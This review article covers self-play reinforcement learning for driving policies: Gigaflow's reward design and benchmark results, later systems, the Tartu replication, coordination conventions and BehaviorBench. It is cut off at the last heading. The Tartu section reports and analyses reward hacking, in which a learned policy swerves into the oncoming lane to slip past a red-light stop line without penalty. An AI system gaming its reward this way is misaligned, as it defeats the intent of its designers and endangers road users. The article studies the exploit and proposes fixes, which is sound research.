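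The full training run took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It simulated a trillion steps, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving. The run cost less than $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of under $5 per million kilometres.

Some skills appeared only after very long training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 10 billion, cars in the lane farthest from the gap sometimes merged, and after 100 billion (90 million km) all of them got through reliably. The cars needed the full trillion steps for a harder test, in which three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights.

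Once the policies drove this well, simulator errors caused a large share of the remaining failures. The simulator counted some cars as having left the road when they had only crossed a gap in the map less than a millimetre wide. The researchers repeatedly trained policies, watched videos of the failures and corrected the simulator.

### The nine reward terms

Gigaflow's reward is a sum of nine terms. Most of the weights vary between road users:

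| Term | Effect | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for reaching a waypoint or the destination | Fixed |
| Collision | Subtracts the weight, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | Subtracts the weight | 0 to 3 |
| Comfort | Subtracts the weight for each kind of harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane | Favours driving in the lane's direction and near a preferred position in it | 0.00025 to 0.025 for direction, 0.00025 to 0.0075 for position |
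| Speed | Adds a little for moving along the lane at over 2.5 metres per second | 0.0025 |
| Reversing | Subtracts a little for driving backwards | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Red light | Subtracts the weight for crossing the stop line | 0 to 1 |
| Time | Subtracts a tiny amount while the road user is moving | 0.000025 |

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call this reward minimalistic, which is debatable. It has nine terms, whose largest and smallest weights differ by a factor of more than 100,000. By comparison, Cornelisse and colleagues reward a policy only for arriving and penalise it only for colliding or leaving the road.

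The description is fair in that no reward term mentions merging, overtaking or giving way, yet the policy learned to do all three. But the designers still had to decide what to reward and how much the weights should vary. They also had to adjust details, such as switching off the time penalty for stationary cars so that they would be more likely to wait at traffic lights.

### Reward conditioning

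At the start of each episode, every road user draws its own reward weights at random, and the policy receives them as an additional input. This is called reward conditioning. Training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{C}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r_C(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

Here $C$ is one road user's set of reward weights, and $r_C(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward under those weights for taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The average over $C$ means that one network has to drive well under all these sets of weights, so it learns a range of driving styles.

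Suppose a waypoint lies just beyond a traffic light that will stay red for ten more seconds, and the junction is empty. Gigaflow's discount factor is 0.999 per step, so waiting ten seconds, or about 33 steps, lowers the waypoint's value from 1 to about 0.97. A driver with a red-light weight of 0.01 does better by driving through, while one with a weight of 0.5 does better by waiting. The same network controls both drivers, and only the weight it receives as input differs.

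The resulting traffic includes cautious drivers, drivers who tend to run red lights and a few who are willing to drive against traffic. The policy can't observe other drivers' weights, so it can't assume an approaching car will stop at a red light or stay on its own side of the road. The designers intended this variety, so a driver with a low red-light weight who runs a light is not reward hacking.

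Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made some drivers erratic. Up to 5% of road users occasionally stop seeing other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason. The policy's inputs don't indicate either condition, even when it is driving the affected car. Training excludes these drivers' experience, so they serve only as hazards for the others.

Engineers can choose the trained policy's driving style by setting the weights, without retraining. For example, setting the collision weight to 3 and the red-light weight to 1 makes the policy drive cautiously and obey traffic lights.

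Even this cautious driver can gain reward by taking some risk. In a collision at 10 metres per second, it loses 5 points: 4 as a penalty and 1 for the waypoint it would have reached. By waiting ten seconds, it loses about 0.03 points. If only these terms counted, it would gain by accepting a collision risk of up to about 0.65% to save ten seconds. That is far too high for a real car, but a stronger discount would make it much higher. In Gigaflow, a reward loses half its value after about three and a half minutes, compared with seven seconds in CaRL.

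### Why red lights last at most ten seconds

Discounting can still make running a long red light worthwhile. Waiting two minutes takes 400 steps and lowers the value of each remaining goal by about a third. For a driver with three waypoints and a destination left to reach, the wait reduces the total by about 1.3 points. The largest possible penalty for running the light is 1 point, so even a driver given that maximum penalty would gain by running it.

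Cusumano-Towner and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting red lights in training to ten seconds, which makes waiting worthwhile for any driver with a substantial red-light weight. They report that the trained policy also waits at the much longer lights in the benchmarks. They attribute this to the network having no memory, so its actions can't depend on how long it has been waiting. The policy behaves well at long red lights because it never learned to maximise its reward there.

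They also removed some traffic lights, left some permanently green and switched off all the lights in a fifth of the episodes. This helped on nuPlan, where the recorded state of a light is often wrong.

### Results on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without any further training. All scores run from 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | Gigaflow | Best earlier system in the comparison |
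|---|---|---|
| CARLA, leaderboard test routes | 93 | 90 (hand-written expert) |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 (hand-written expert) |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 (hand-written expert) |
| nuPlan, reacting traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 (Diffusion-ES, a planner that uses a diffusion model) |
| Waymax, IDM traffic | 99.2 | 94.3 (cloned policy) |

CARLA is the least independent of these tests because the policy trained on altered CARLA maps, although the traffic and the staged hazards were new to it. Both Gigaflow and the hand-written expert received the exact positions of all road users. The expert never left the road, but Gigaflow sometimes did on two of the three sets of routes.

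Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one. It multiplies the share of scenarios without a collision or off-road driving by the distance covered relative to the human driver, capped at 100%. Gigaflow collided in 0.43% of scenarios and the cloned policy in 4.59%. Even the recorded human drives led to collisions in 0.61%, possibly because the IDM cars around them no longer followed the recordings exactly.

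The benchmarks use different standards for good driving. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, the penalty for running a red light in CARLA is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle. nuPlan does not penalise red-light violations, but it penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress. A car that is close to a light when it turns red can therefore score better on nuPlan by driving through. A high nuPlan score is not evidence that a policy obeys traffic lights, and developers could raise a reward-conditioned policy's score by lowering the weight it gives to red-light violations.

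WOSAC, Waymo's benchmark for simulated road users, measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.72 for the recordings and 0.66 for the best model trained on human data. A policy that never moves scores 0.50, so the useful part of the scale is narrow. Gigaflow's weakest point was speed, and its training included no data on how fast people usually drive. In Waymax, it also covered 7% more distance than the human drivers did in the same time.

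### Who caused the collisions

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every collision on nuPlan and Waymax. On nuPlan, there were 15 in 1,118 scenarios:

- Nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or an invalid starting position. In some cases, another road user appeared inside the car.
- In four, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was stationary or trying to get out of the way.
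- In the other two, another road user ran a red light.

The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios. The researchers attributed 104 to IDM cars doing things the policy could not avoid, such as swerving straight into its car. In another 78, the policy's car was already touching something at the start, usually a pedestrian. They judged the remaining five to be avoidable and the policy's fault, but found contributing factors in those too, such as perception errors or aggressive IDM cars.

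The policy's developers made these judgements and had an interest in the result, but they published videos of the failures, so others can check the judgements. The review of Waymax covers only collisions, although the policy also left the road in 0.43% of scenarios, or about 190. The recorded human drives left the road in 0.32%, which suggests many of these cases may be map errors.

The explanation is less complete for CARLA. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 33% of violations in CARLA to gridlock caused by its own traffic, 20% to pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road, and 16% to imprecise checks of stop signs and red lights. These causes account for only 69% of the violations, although the researchers say the vast majority of violations on the benchmarks come from flaws in the benchmarks themselves.

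### Three million kilometres between incidents

In Gigaflow's best-known result, its policy drives an average of 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years, between incidents, defined as any collision or departure from the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the United States and, from another study, one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco.

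The figure comes from worlds with 50 vehicles, all controlled by the same policy and set to drive cautiously. The researchers removed the random noise from the vehicles' movements and used CARLA's normal traffic lights. They also let the policy make 15 decisions per second instead of about three, and made the vehicles seem slightly larger to it so it would leave more room. The smallest vehicle was 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so there were no pedestrians or cyclists.

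The result therefore measures how reliably cautious copies of the policy avoid one another. The copies share the same conventions, and the test includes none of the agents that ran red lights or drove erratically in training. The result is useful for building a stable traffic simulator, but it is little evidence of how safely the policy would drive among people. A policy can overfit to its training partners, and a test with only copies of the policy can't reveal this.

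The Waymax results show how much the traffic matters. The 44,097 eight-second scenarios add up to 98 hours of driving. Counting only the five collisions that the developers blamed on the policy, there was one every 20 hours. The scenarios may be harder than average driving, so this isn't a fair estimate of the policy's everyday crash rate either. But the difference between 20 hours and 17.5 years is too large to treat the 17.5-year figure as a general measure of robustness.

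Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the policy only in simulation and largely left out the perception system. They write that the policy must be transferred to real vehicles before any claims can be made about the physical world.

### What later systems found

Several teams have built on Gigaflow's design, though most changed it too much for their results to count as an exact replication. Sisask and colleagues in Tartu followed it fairly closely, but their policies scored lower than Gigaflow's on CARLA and Waymax.

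Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), from the company Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley, built *TerraZero* to fill gaps in Gigaflow's training worlds. They objected that Gigaflow used only variants of a few artificial maps, had no crashed vehicles, construction zones or jaywalking pedestrians, and modelled a truck as just a larger car. TerraZero uses real street layouts from the Waymo and nuPlan data as well as CARLA maps. It adds the missing hazards as rule-based road users and gives trucks, cars, cyclists and pedestrians different physics.

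Like Gigaflow, TerraZero trains without human demonstrations. Wu and colleagues report that a single policy scored highest on both nuPlan's standard test set and InterPlan, a benchmark of rarer and more interactive situations. To their knowledge, no other fully learned policy had done this. Their policies also learned to drive on the left on maps that required it.

They also claim a large speed advantage, with 2.8 million steps per second on eight graphics processors against 530,000 for Gigaflow. But 530,000 matches Gigaflow's training speed without its filter. Gigaflow reached 1.2 million with the filter, so the real advantage is probably smaller.

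*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, tested whether all road users should share one set of rules. It kept Gigaflow's kind of reward for vehicles but used separate rewards for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians, for instance, no longer get a reward for following a lane. Each type of road user also has its own physics and its own output layers in the network.

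SHRED scored 0.631 for realism on WOSAC, slightly above Gigaflow's 0.619. When Chang and colleagues gave all road users the same physics, rewards and output layers, SHRED's score fell to 0.604. The two versions otherwise share a training method, so the drop supports their case for treating road users differently. The comparison with Gigaflow is less direct because Gigaflow used a simple script for pedestrians on this benchmark, while SHRED used its learned policy. The claim that one Gigaflow policy can drive all road users therefore holds only in its own simulator.

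*DriveZero* (2026), from the car maker Xiaomi, raises the question of how much self-play contributes to benchmark scores. Its driving policy, DriveRL, has 5.7 million parameters and learns by PPO in nuPlan scenes, without imitating human drivers. By default, the policy controls only one car, while the other vehicles mostly follow IDM and the pedestrians replay their recorded movements.

This version averaged 93.0 over three nuPlan test sets, each run with both replayed and reacting traffic. The average rose to 93.6 when the policy could simulate several possible actions for a few steps before choosing one. Gigaflow's 93.8 comes from one test set with reacting traffic only, so the scores aren't directly comparable. They are still close enough to show that a policy can do very well on nuPlan without self-play.

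Xiaomi's team also let the policy control some of the other vehicles, but found only a small benefit on nuPlan. They attribute this to the benchmark's reactive vehicles, which follow IDM, so a policy gains little there from learning to handle more natural traffic. They still use the self-play version for real-world deployment because they expect it to prepare the policy better for how human drivers respond.

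## The Tartu replication: driving around a red light

Sisask and colleagues want to put a self-play policy on the roads of Tartu. Their smaller version of Gigaflow drove worse than the original. Their paper is still one of the most useful in this area, because they inspected the policy's failures by hand and sorted them by cause. The failure at red lights is the clearest case so far of reward hacking in self-play driving.

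### Gigaflow's method in one city

Sisask and colleagues trained their policy on a single high-definition map of Tartu, without human driving data. They consider using one map realistic for a policy that will drive in only one city, because a good map of that city will be available.

The Tartu project built on the PufferDrive simulator. By default, PufferDrive gives a policy +1 for reaching its goal, −1 for hitting another vehicle, −1 for leaving the road and a very small penalty for jerky driving. It has no default reward or penalty related to traffic lights or stop lines, and traffic lights were still a planned feature when version 2.0 came out. The Tartu project therefore added the red-light penalty to the standard simulator.

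As in Gigaflow, each simulated driver has its own randomly drawn reward weights. There is no reward for giving way at a stop line or letting pedestrians cross.

Sisask and colleagues trained two networks, each with about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow. The first, a Deep Sets network, processes each nearby object separately and then merges the results. The second, a Transformer, can also relate objects to one another, such as a braking car and the pedestrian in front of it. In Waymax, the Deep Sets policy collided in 4.3% of scenarios and the Transformer in 2.2%, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. The tests of traffic rules described below used only the Transformer, because someone had to judge each drive by eye.

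### The gap beside the line

In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a line across the lane that leads into the junction. A car that crosses the line while the light is red receives a penalty. The line stops at the middle of the road, presumably because the light doesn't apply to cars leaving the junction on the other side.

Suppose each lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car is 1.8 metres wide. When the car drives in the middle of its lane, its centre is 1.75 metres to the right of the road's centre line. To clear the end of the stop line, the car has to shift 2.65 metres to the left, which puts its centre 0.9 metres past the centre line. If it makes this shift over the last 20 metres before the junction and returns to its side over the next 20, the detour adds less than half a metre. At 36 km/h, the extra distance takes about a twentieth of a second.

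The car then enters the junction on red from the wrong side of the road and receives no red-light penalty. This is more dangerous than running the light in the correct lane, because the car may meet oncoming traffic as well as crossing traffic.

### Waiting, crossing or going round

A small calculation shows when this pays. It is an illustration that borrows Gigaflow's published weights, not a reconstruction of the Tartu training, where the weights may differ. It assumes the following:

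- The light stays red for another ten seconds.
- The junction and the oncoming lane are empty, so there is no risk of a collision.
- A waypoint worth 1 point lies just beyond the junction, and no later reward counts.
- The red-light penalty is 0.5, the middle of Gigaflow's range.
- Going round means two seconds in the oncoming lane at 10 metres per second, and costs no extra time.

If the wait takes $n$ steps, the red-light penalty is $p$ and the total penalty for driving on the wrong side is $w$, the three scores are

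$$\text{wait: } \gamma^{n}, \qquad \text{cross: } 1-p, \qquad \text{go round: } 1-w.$$

Gigaflow's penalty for driving against the lane's direction grows with speed. If we ignore a tiny term for the car's angle to the lane, a car heading straight against traffic at $v$ metres per second loses $a(1+bv)$ points per second, where $a$ is between 0.00025 and 0.025 and $b$ is between 0 and 1. The total penalty $w$ for two seconds at 10 metres per second is therefore between 0.0005 and 0.55.

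| Choice | Score |
|---|---|
| Wait for green | 0.97 |
| Cross the line on red | 0.50 |
| Go round, lowest wrong-way weights | 1.00 |
| Go round, highest wrong-way weights | 0.45 |

A driver with very low wrong-way weights does best by going around the red light. This beats waiting by only 0.03 points, but reinforcement learning can learn from small gains if they are reliable. A driver with the highest wrong-way weights does best by waiting.

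Increasing the red-light penalty would not help. It would lower the score for crossing the line, which is already the worse choice for both drivers, but would not change whether waiting scores better than going round. That depends on the wrong-way penalty and how much waiting lowers the score.

How much the driver loses by waiting depends heavily on the discount factor. Gigaflow uses 0.999 per 0.3-second step. With the 0.99 per tenth of a second that Cornelisse and colleagues use, the waypoint would be worth only 0.37 after a ten-second wait. Even the driver with the highest wrong-way weights would then gain by going around the light, and would gain slightly more by driving straight over the line.

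The gain of 0.03 assumes an empty road, and the exploit is less rewarding in traffic. Gigaflow's penalty for a collision at this speed is up to 4 points, so a collision risk of less than 1% would cancel the gain. But the Tartu policy receives the exact positions and speeds of the objects around it, so it can often tell whether the oncoming lane is clear.

### Most red-light violations had another cause

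Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 of their policy's red-light violations in CARLA. In 18 of them (about 16%), the car drove around the line. The rest came from a mismatch between the rule the policy had trained with and the rule CARLA uses to count violations.

Such a mismatch is easy to create, because "running a red light" has several reasonable definitions. Suppose one rule checks the light when the front bumper reaches the line, and another when the rear bumper leaves it. A car 4.5 metres long takes 0.9 seconds to pass over the line at 18 km/h. If the light turns red in that time, the car has obeyed the first rule and broken the second. Training with the first rule doesn't penalise this, so the policy may do it at many lights.

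Traffic authorities also have to define what counts as running a red light. According to *What is running a red light?*, a guide by Prince George's County, Maryland, to its red-light cameras, a driver already in the junction when the light turns red, for example while waiting to turn left, has not run it. The county also lets drivers turn right on red after a complete stop, unless a sign forbids it. A simulator with a simpler rule would count some of these drivers as violators.

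The two groups of violations need different fixes. A car that drives around the line exploits a fault in the training reward. In the mismatch cases, the policy roughly followed the rule it was trained on, but the benchmark applied a different one. Closing the loophole would have removed at most about a sixth of the inspected violations, while training with CARLA's rule could have removed most of the rest. But if the Tartu rule was as sensible as CARLA's, switching rules might improve the score without making the car safer.

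The sample contains only drives that CARLA counted as violations, so it doesn't show how often the policy drove around a light without CARLA recording a violation, or how often it would drive around one on the streets of Tartu.

Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a car's score is multiplied by 0.7 for each red light it runs and by 0.8 for each stop sign, whatever the cause. A car that completes its route but runs one red light and two stop signs scores about 45 out of 100.

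### Stop signs and right of way

The team also inspected 117 stop-sign violations. The training reward had no term for stop signs, so the policy had no loophole to exploit here. Stopping takes time, and the reward didn't compensate for it.

A policy could still have learned to use stop lines to decide who goes first. To test this, Sisask and colleagues built 63 scenes on the Tartu map in which two cars meet at a junction or roundabout. One car is on the main road, and the other has to cross a stop line to enter from a side road. The same policy drove both cars, which were placed so that they would collide if both kept their speed.

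There were no collisions. The car on the main road gave way in 37 of the 63 scenes (59%), and the car behind the stop line gave way in the other 26 (41%), although the rules of the road required that car to yield. The difference could be due to chance, since 63 coin tosses often give a split at least this uneven.

Sisask and colleagues then hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the tests. In 62 of the 63 scenes, the same car gave way as before. In the remaining scene, the car on the side road had gone first when it could see its stop line, but unexpectedly gave way when it couldn't. The policy evidently uses something other than stop lines to decide who goes first, such as the cars' speeds and distances.

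This convention works between two copies of the policy, but it could fail with human drivers. A human on the main road expects the car at the stop line to wait and may not brake. A human behind the policy's car may not expect it to slow down on the main road for no visible reason. The absence of collisions therefore shows that the policy can negotiate a junction with a copy of itself, which is a different skill from obeying a stop sign.

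### Pedestrians at crosswalks

Pedestrians can't use the same convention to negotiate, because the policy doesn't control them in these tests. In the first 64 crosswalk scenes, a pedestrian waited at the side of the road to cross, and the car stopped for them 39% of the time.

In the second version of the same scenes, the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, whatever the car did:

| What the car did | Share of scenes |
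|---|---|
| Stopped in front of the crosswalk | 14% |
| Drove over it behind the pedestrian | 71% |
| Drove over it in front of the pedestrian | 15% |

Sisask and colleagues count the first two rows as yielding, for a total of 85%. They note that the policy received no reward for yielding and describe its behaviour as inconsistent.

The 85% figure is generous, because a car can pass behind a pedestrian just by avoiding collisions with anything that moves, without having learned that people have priority at a crosswalk. The waiting pedestrians are a better test of priority because the car can drive on without hitting anyone, and the policy usually drove on. It is less clear why it stopped for 39% of them, but it may slow down when a pedestrian is close enough to step in front of it.

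Passing behind a pedestrian also depends on predicting their movement. The pedestrians in this test never hesitated or turned back, but a real pedestrian might do either on seeing a car approach without slowing down.

### Counting on other drivers to cooperate

In CARLA, the policy also got into deadlocks with oncoming cars, where both cars stood still and neither made room. In self-play, the oncoming car is another copy of the policy, and the two can learn to resolve these deadlocks together, but CARLA's cars follow a script and took no part in that training. Sisask and colleagues list relying too much on other vehicles' cooperation as one likely reason their policies did worse than Gigaflow's.

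The failures in Waymax include similar cases. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 of them:

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle appeared in front of the car or inside it | 20% |
| The car drove too close to the road edge and hit it | 18% |
| The car's rear end hit the edge as it turned away | 14% |
| The car hit a vehicle that braked ahead of it or came from the side | 14% |
| The car left too little room when passing another vehicle | 13% |
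| The car moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it | 11% |
| Other | 10% |

The explanation best fits the 11% of failures in which the car moved into an occupied lane, because a copy of the policy might well have braked for it. But in nearly half of the failures, the car misjudged its distance to the road edge or to a vehicle it was passing, and most of those have little to do with cooperation. Speed may have contributed, since the Transformer policy drove 20% farther than the human drivers did in the same time, compared with only 7% farther for Gigaflow's policy.

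A few failures in CARLA cannot reasonably be blamed on the policy. CARLA represents light poles as boxes that extend over the lane, so the team left the poles out of the policy's observations, and the car occasionally hit one. The only pedestrian collision happened when the pedestrian appeared on the road close to the car.

### Rules that the policy did learn

The policy did learn to turn from the correct lane. In 128 scenes, the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn and had to change lanes first. It failed to do so only once.

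Even here, the car didn't drive the way an instructor would teach. It usually changed lanes early and gradually before right turns, but before left turns it waited to change lanes until one to three seconds ahead. That is good enough among copies of itself that can react to it, but it gives a human in the next lane very little warning.

The reward weights also had the intended effect on driving style. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference, because the penalty already outweighed what a car gained by leaving the road.

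Collisions followed a different pattern, because one careless driver is enough to cause them. In 49% of collisions, one of the cars had a collision weight below 0.1. About a tenth of drivers had a weight that low, so random pairing would put one of them in about 19% of pairs. The other car's weight made little difference, which suggests that a careful driver has limited ability to avoid a careless one.

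### Possible fixes

To prevent the red-light exploit, Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red. The penalty would cover the area behind the line, so a car could no longer avoid it by entering from the oncoming lane.

The new rule would need exceptions. Cars from the crossing road enter the same junction on a green light, and a car that entered legally may still be there when its light turns red. If the rule penalised that car, the policy might learn to rush out of the junction or to avoid waiting in it for a left turn. So the simulator would have to record where each car came from and what its light showed when it entered. Alternatively, it could extend the line across the whole road and penalise only cars that cross it towards the junction.

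Sisask and colleagues also suggest a penalty for passing pedestrians who are waiting to cross. Stop lines are harder, because a car may stop completely and then pull out in front of someone, or it may give way correctly by slowing down early. They write that they have not found a general algorithm for deciding whether a car has yielded. They suggest adding human driving data for rules like this one, which people recognise but can't easily write down.

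They also propose larger networks and longer training. That should help with clearance errors, and perhaps with crowded junctions, since some of Gigaflow's skills appeared only after a trillion steps. It probably won't fix the red-light exploit, because more training makes a policy better at collecting reward. As long as driving around the line increases reward, a larger policy may just do it more skilfully.

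### Why did Gigaflow run so few red lights?

Gigaflow also penalises a car for crossing a stop line on red, yet its policy ran few lights in CARLA. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it on three sets of routes, the policy ran red lights less often than a hand-written expert on two and about as often on the third. It also ran hardly any stop signs, although the only stop-line penalty in the detailed description of its reward is for red lights.

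The wrong-way penalty may be part of the answer. In the calculation above, with weights drawn at random from Gigaflow's ranges, only about 15% of drivers would gain by going round the light. For their long test of self-play traffic, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set both wrong-way weights to their maximum, which makes waiting much better than going round. If they used similar settings in CARLA, the policy had little reason to go round a light.

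Gigaflow's red lights last only 0.3 to 10 seconds in training, which further reduces the incentive to drive around them. The average wait reduces the reward by even less than the 0.03 points in the example. Gains this small may also fall below the threshold at which Gigaflow discards a moment from training, in which case the policy would rarely learn from them.

A simpler possible explanation is that the loophole never existed in Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' simulator. They don't say how far their stop lines extend across the road, but lines that also block the oncoming lane for cars heading into the junction would rule it out. Retraining the Tartu policy with Gigaflow's wrong-way penalty as the only change would show whether that penalty is enough to close the loophole.

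## BehaviorBench: self-play policies in unfamiliar traffic

The Tartu policy and its copies decided who went first by a convention that human drivers don't share. In May 2026, Distelzweig and colleagues released BehaviorBench, a benchmark that tests self-play policies in kinds of traffic they have never trained with.

### A game with two drivers

Two cars meet head-on on a narrow road without markings. Each driver has to swerve to their own left or right, at the same moment and without signalling. If both go left or both go right, they pass safely and each scores 1. Otherwise they crash and each scores −1.

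| | Second driver swerves left | Second driver swerves right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves left | 1 | −1 |
| First driver swerves right | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the first driver swerves right with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. The expected score for each of them is

$$U(p,q) = (2p-1)(2q-1).$$

If everyone else always swerves right, $q$ is 1 and a driver's score is $2p-1$, which is highest when the driver always swerves right too. A driver who swerves left once in ten meetings scores 0.8 instead of 1. The same argument holds if everyone else always swerves left. Each convention is therefore stable, and is called a Nash equilibrium, because no driver can do better by changing alone.

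In self-play both drivers use the same policy, so $q = p$ and the score is $(2p-1)^2$. An untrained policy starts near $p = 0.5$, where the score is 0. If chance puts $p$ at 0.51, swerving right works slightly better than swerving left, so training makes it more probable, which increases its advantage. If chance puts $p$ at 0.49, the same process leads to the left. Both runs end with a perfect score of 1, so engineers can't tell from the score which convention the policy learned.

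When a policy from the first run, which swerves right with probability $p$, meets one from the second, which swerves right with probability $1-p$, their expected score is $-(2p-1)^2$. Partly trained policies with $p = 0.9$ score 0.64 with copies of themselves and −0.64 with policies from the other run. Fully trained policies score 1 and −1 respectively, so every mixed meeting ends in a crash. In this game, more training raises the score with copies and lowers the score with policies from the other run by the same amount.

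A reward for driving in the lane's direction can determine which side of the road a policy uses. But drivers also coordinate on who goes first through a gap, how late to brake and how much room to leave, and reward functions rarely cover these.

### Evidence from other games

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) ran a larger version of the driving game. Ten agents moved around a grid, and each saw only its own surroundings. An agent received 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 5 for hitting another agent. In 20 training runs, some populations learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent scored less when the other nine had learned to drive on the opposite side.

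Most coordination problems have more than two solutions. In another of their experiments, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 meaningless symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18, or 6,840, ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Pairs that trained together communicated well, but a speaker and a listener from different pairs did poorly.

In the card game Hanabi, self-play agents can score far lower with unfamiliar partners. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints to reach a shared score of up to 25. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 agents separately with the same self-play algorithm. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. In one mismatched pair, the first agent used a colour hint to mean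 "discard your first card", and the second read it as "play your second card".

To fix this, Hu and colleagues relabelled the colours at random for each partner during training, so that no convention could depend on a particular colour. This raised the score between separately trained agents to 15.32. They also had 20 members of a board game club play with two bots that included further improvements. The members averaged 15.75 points with the bot trained on relabelled colours and 9.15 with an ordinary self-play bot.

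The equivalent in the two-driver game would be to mirror the road at random for one of the drivers. Swerving would then score 0 on average, whichever side the policy chose. If the drivers could also stop, and stopping always scored 0.5, they would learn to stop. Stopping is safe with an unfamiliar driver, but it is unnecessary with people who keep right, and a policy can't learn that convention from this kind of training.

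A policy that scores well with people may still not be the partner they prefer. *The Convention Gap* (2026), a study of how people and AI agents cooperate in Hanabi, cites earlier research in which people preferred rule-based partners to ones trained by reinforcement learning, although the two kinds scored similarly.

Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, mixes competition with cooperation, because players can support each other's moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied the version without conversation. Their self-play agent, DORA, was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the full game, a single agent based on human data did extremely badly among six copies of DORA, but a single DORA also did poorly among six agents based on human data. Lack of skill alone can't explain both results. The two types of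 agent had apparently learned different ways of playing, each of which worked only among agents of the same type.

In a follow-up, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue that self-play can't guarantee good results with humans in games that involve cooperation, even with unlimited computing power. They got much better results with people by keeping the self-play policy close to one learned from human games.

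### How BehaviorBench works

Most driving benchmarks with reactive traffic use IDM, the car-following formula. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that its cars are too uniform and cooperative to show whether a policy can handle other drivers. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism and replace nuPlan's IDM cars with a learned traffic model.

BehaviorBench runs in the PufferDrive simulator and takes its starting scenes from Waymo's recordings. It has two sets of 1,000 scenes, one random and one made up of the most interactive scenes, as scored by a weighted sum of six measures. The largest weight goes to the number of road users whose recorded path crosses the tested car's, followed by the time the car spends within three seconds of a collision. The sum is halved if the car can reach its destination without turning or changing lanes.

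The tested policy controls one car. The other vehicles can be IDM cars, replayed cars, self-play cars or SMART cars. The self-play cars run copies of a policy trained with PPO and a simple reward for arriving, with penalties for colliding and leaving the road. The SMART cars run a model cloned from human driving in Waymo's data.

- **Reward-conditioned:** a single self-play policy set to drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, or a mixture of all three.

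Each drive receives the score

$$(1-F)(1-R)\,G\,\big(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{lane}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}\big).$$

$F$ is 1 if the car causes a collision, $R$ is 1 if it leaves the road, and $G$ is 1 if it reaches its destination. Each is 0 otherwise. A single failure therefore reduces the scene's score to zero. The three style scores run from 0 to 1. $S_{\text{comfort}}$ falls with harsh acceleration and jerk, $S_{\text{lane}}$ is the share of time the car points within 15 degrees of its lane's direction, and $S_{\text{centre}}$ falls with the car's distance from the middle of the lane. The final score is the average over all scenes, multiplied by 100.

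BehaviorBench doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so it can't detect anything like the Tartu policy's detour around a red light.

### The drop outside self-play traffic

The table shows scores on the interactive scenes. Each row is a planner that controls the tested car, and each column is a kind of surrounding traffic. PDM is PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that scored well on nuPlan.

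| Planner | Self-play traffic | Aggressive | SMART | IDM | Cautious | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 58.4 | 48.5 | 46.7 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| SMART | 33.3 | 34.9 | 36.2 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 |
| PDM | 29.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 24.0 | 16.5 | 20.6 |
| IDM | 20.5 | 19.6 | 15.7 | 15.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 |

The self-play policy has the highest score of these planners on difficult scenes in every column, even in unfamiliar traffic. But it loses about a fifth of its score when IDM cars replace its copies, and about a third when replayed cars do.

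The score of 59.5 is close to the most this policy could achieve with its style of driving. Driving among copies of itself, it reached its destination in 96.9% of scenes. But it drives roughly, with average style scores of 0.25 for comfort, 0.73 for lane direction and 0.64 for centring. With these style scores, even a policy that never failed would get only about 61 points.

In IDM traffic, the policy arrived in 80.2% of scenes, caused a collision in 4.0% and left the road in 0.4%. In the remaining 15% or so, it ran out of time or had a collision that wasn't its fault. In log replay, it arrived in 63.7% of scenes and caused a collision in 21.2%. The drop was smaller in the random scenes of ordinary traffic, where the policy scored 64.0 among its copies, 58.8 among IDM cars and 53.1 in log replay.

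### Is the other traffic simply harder?

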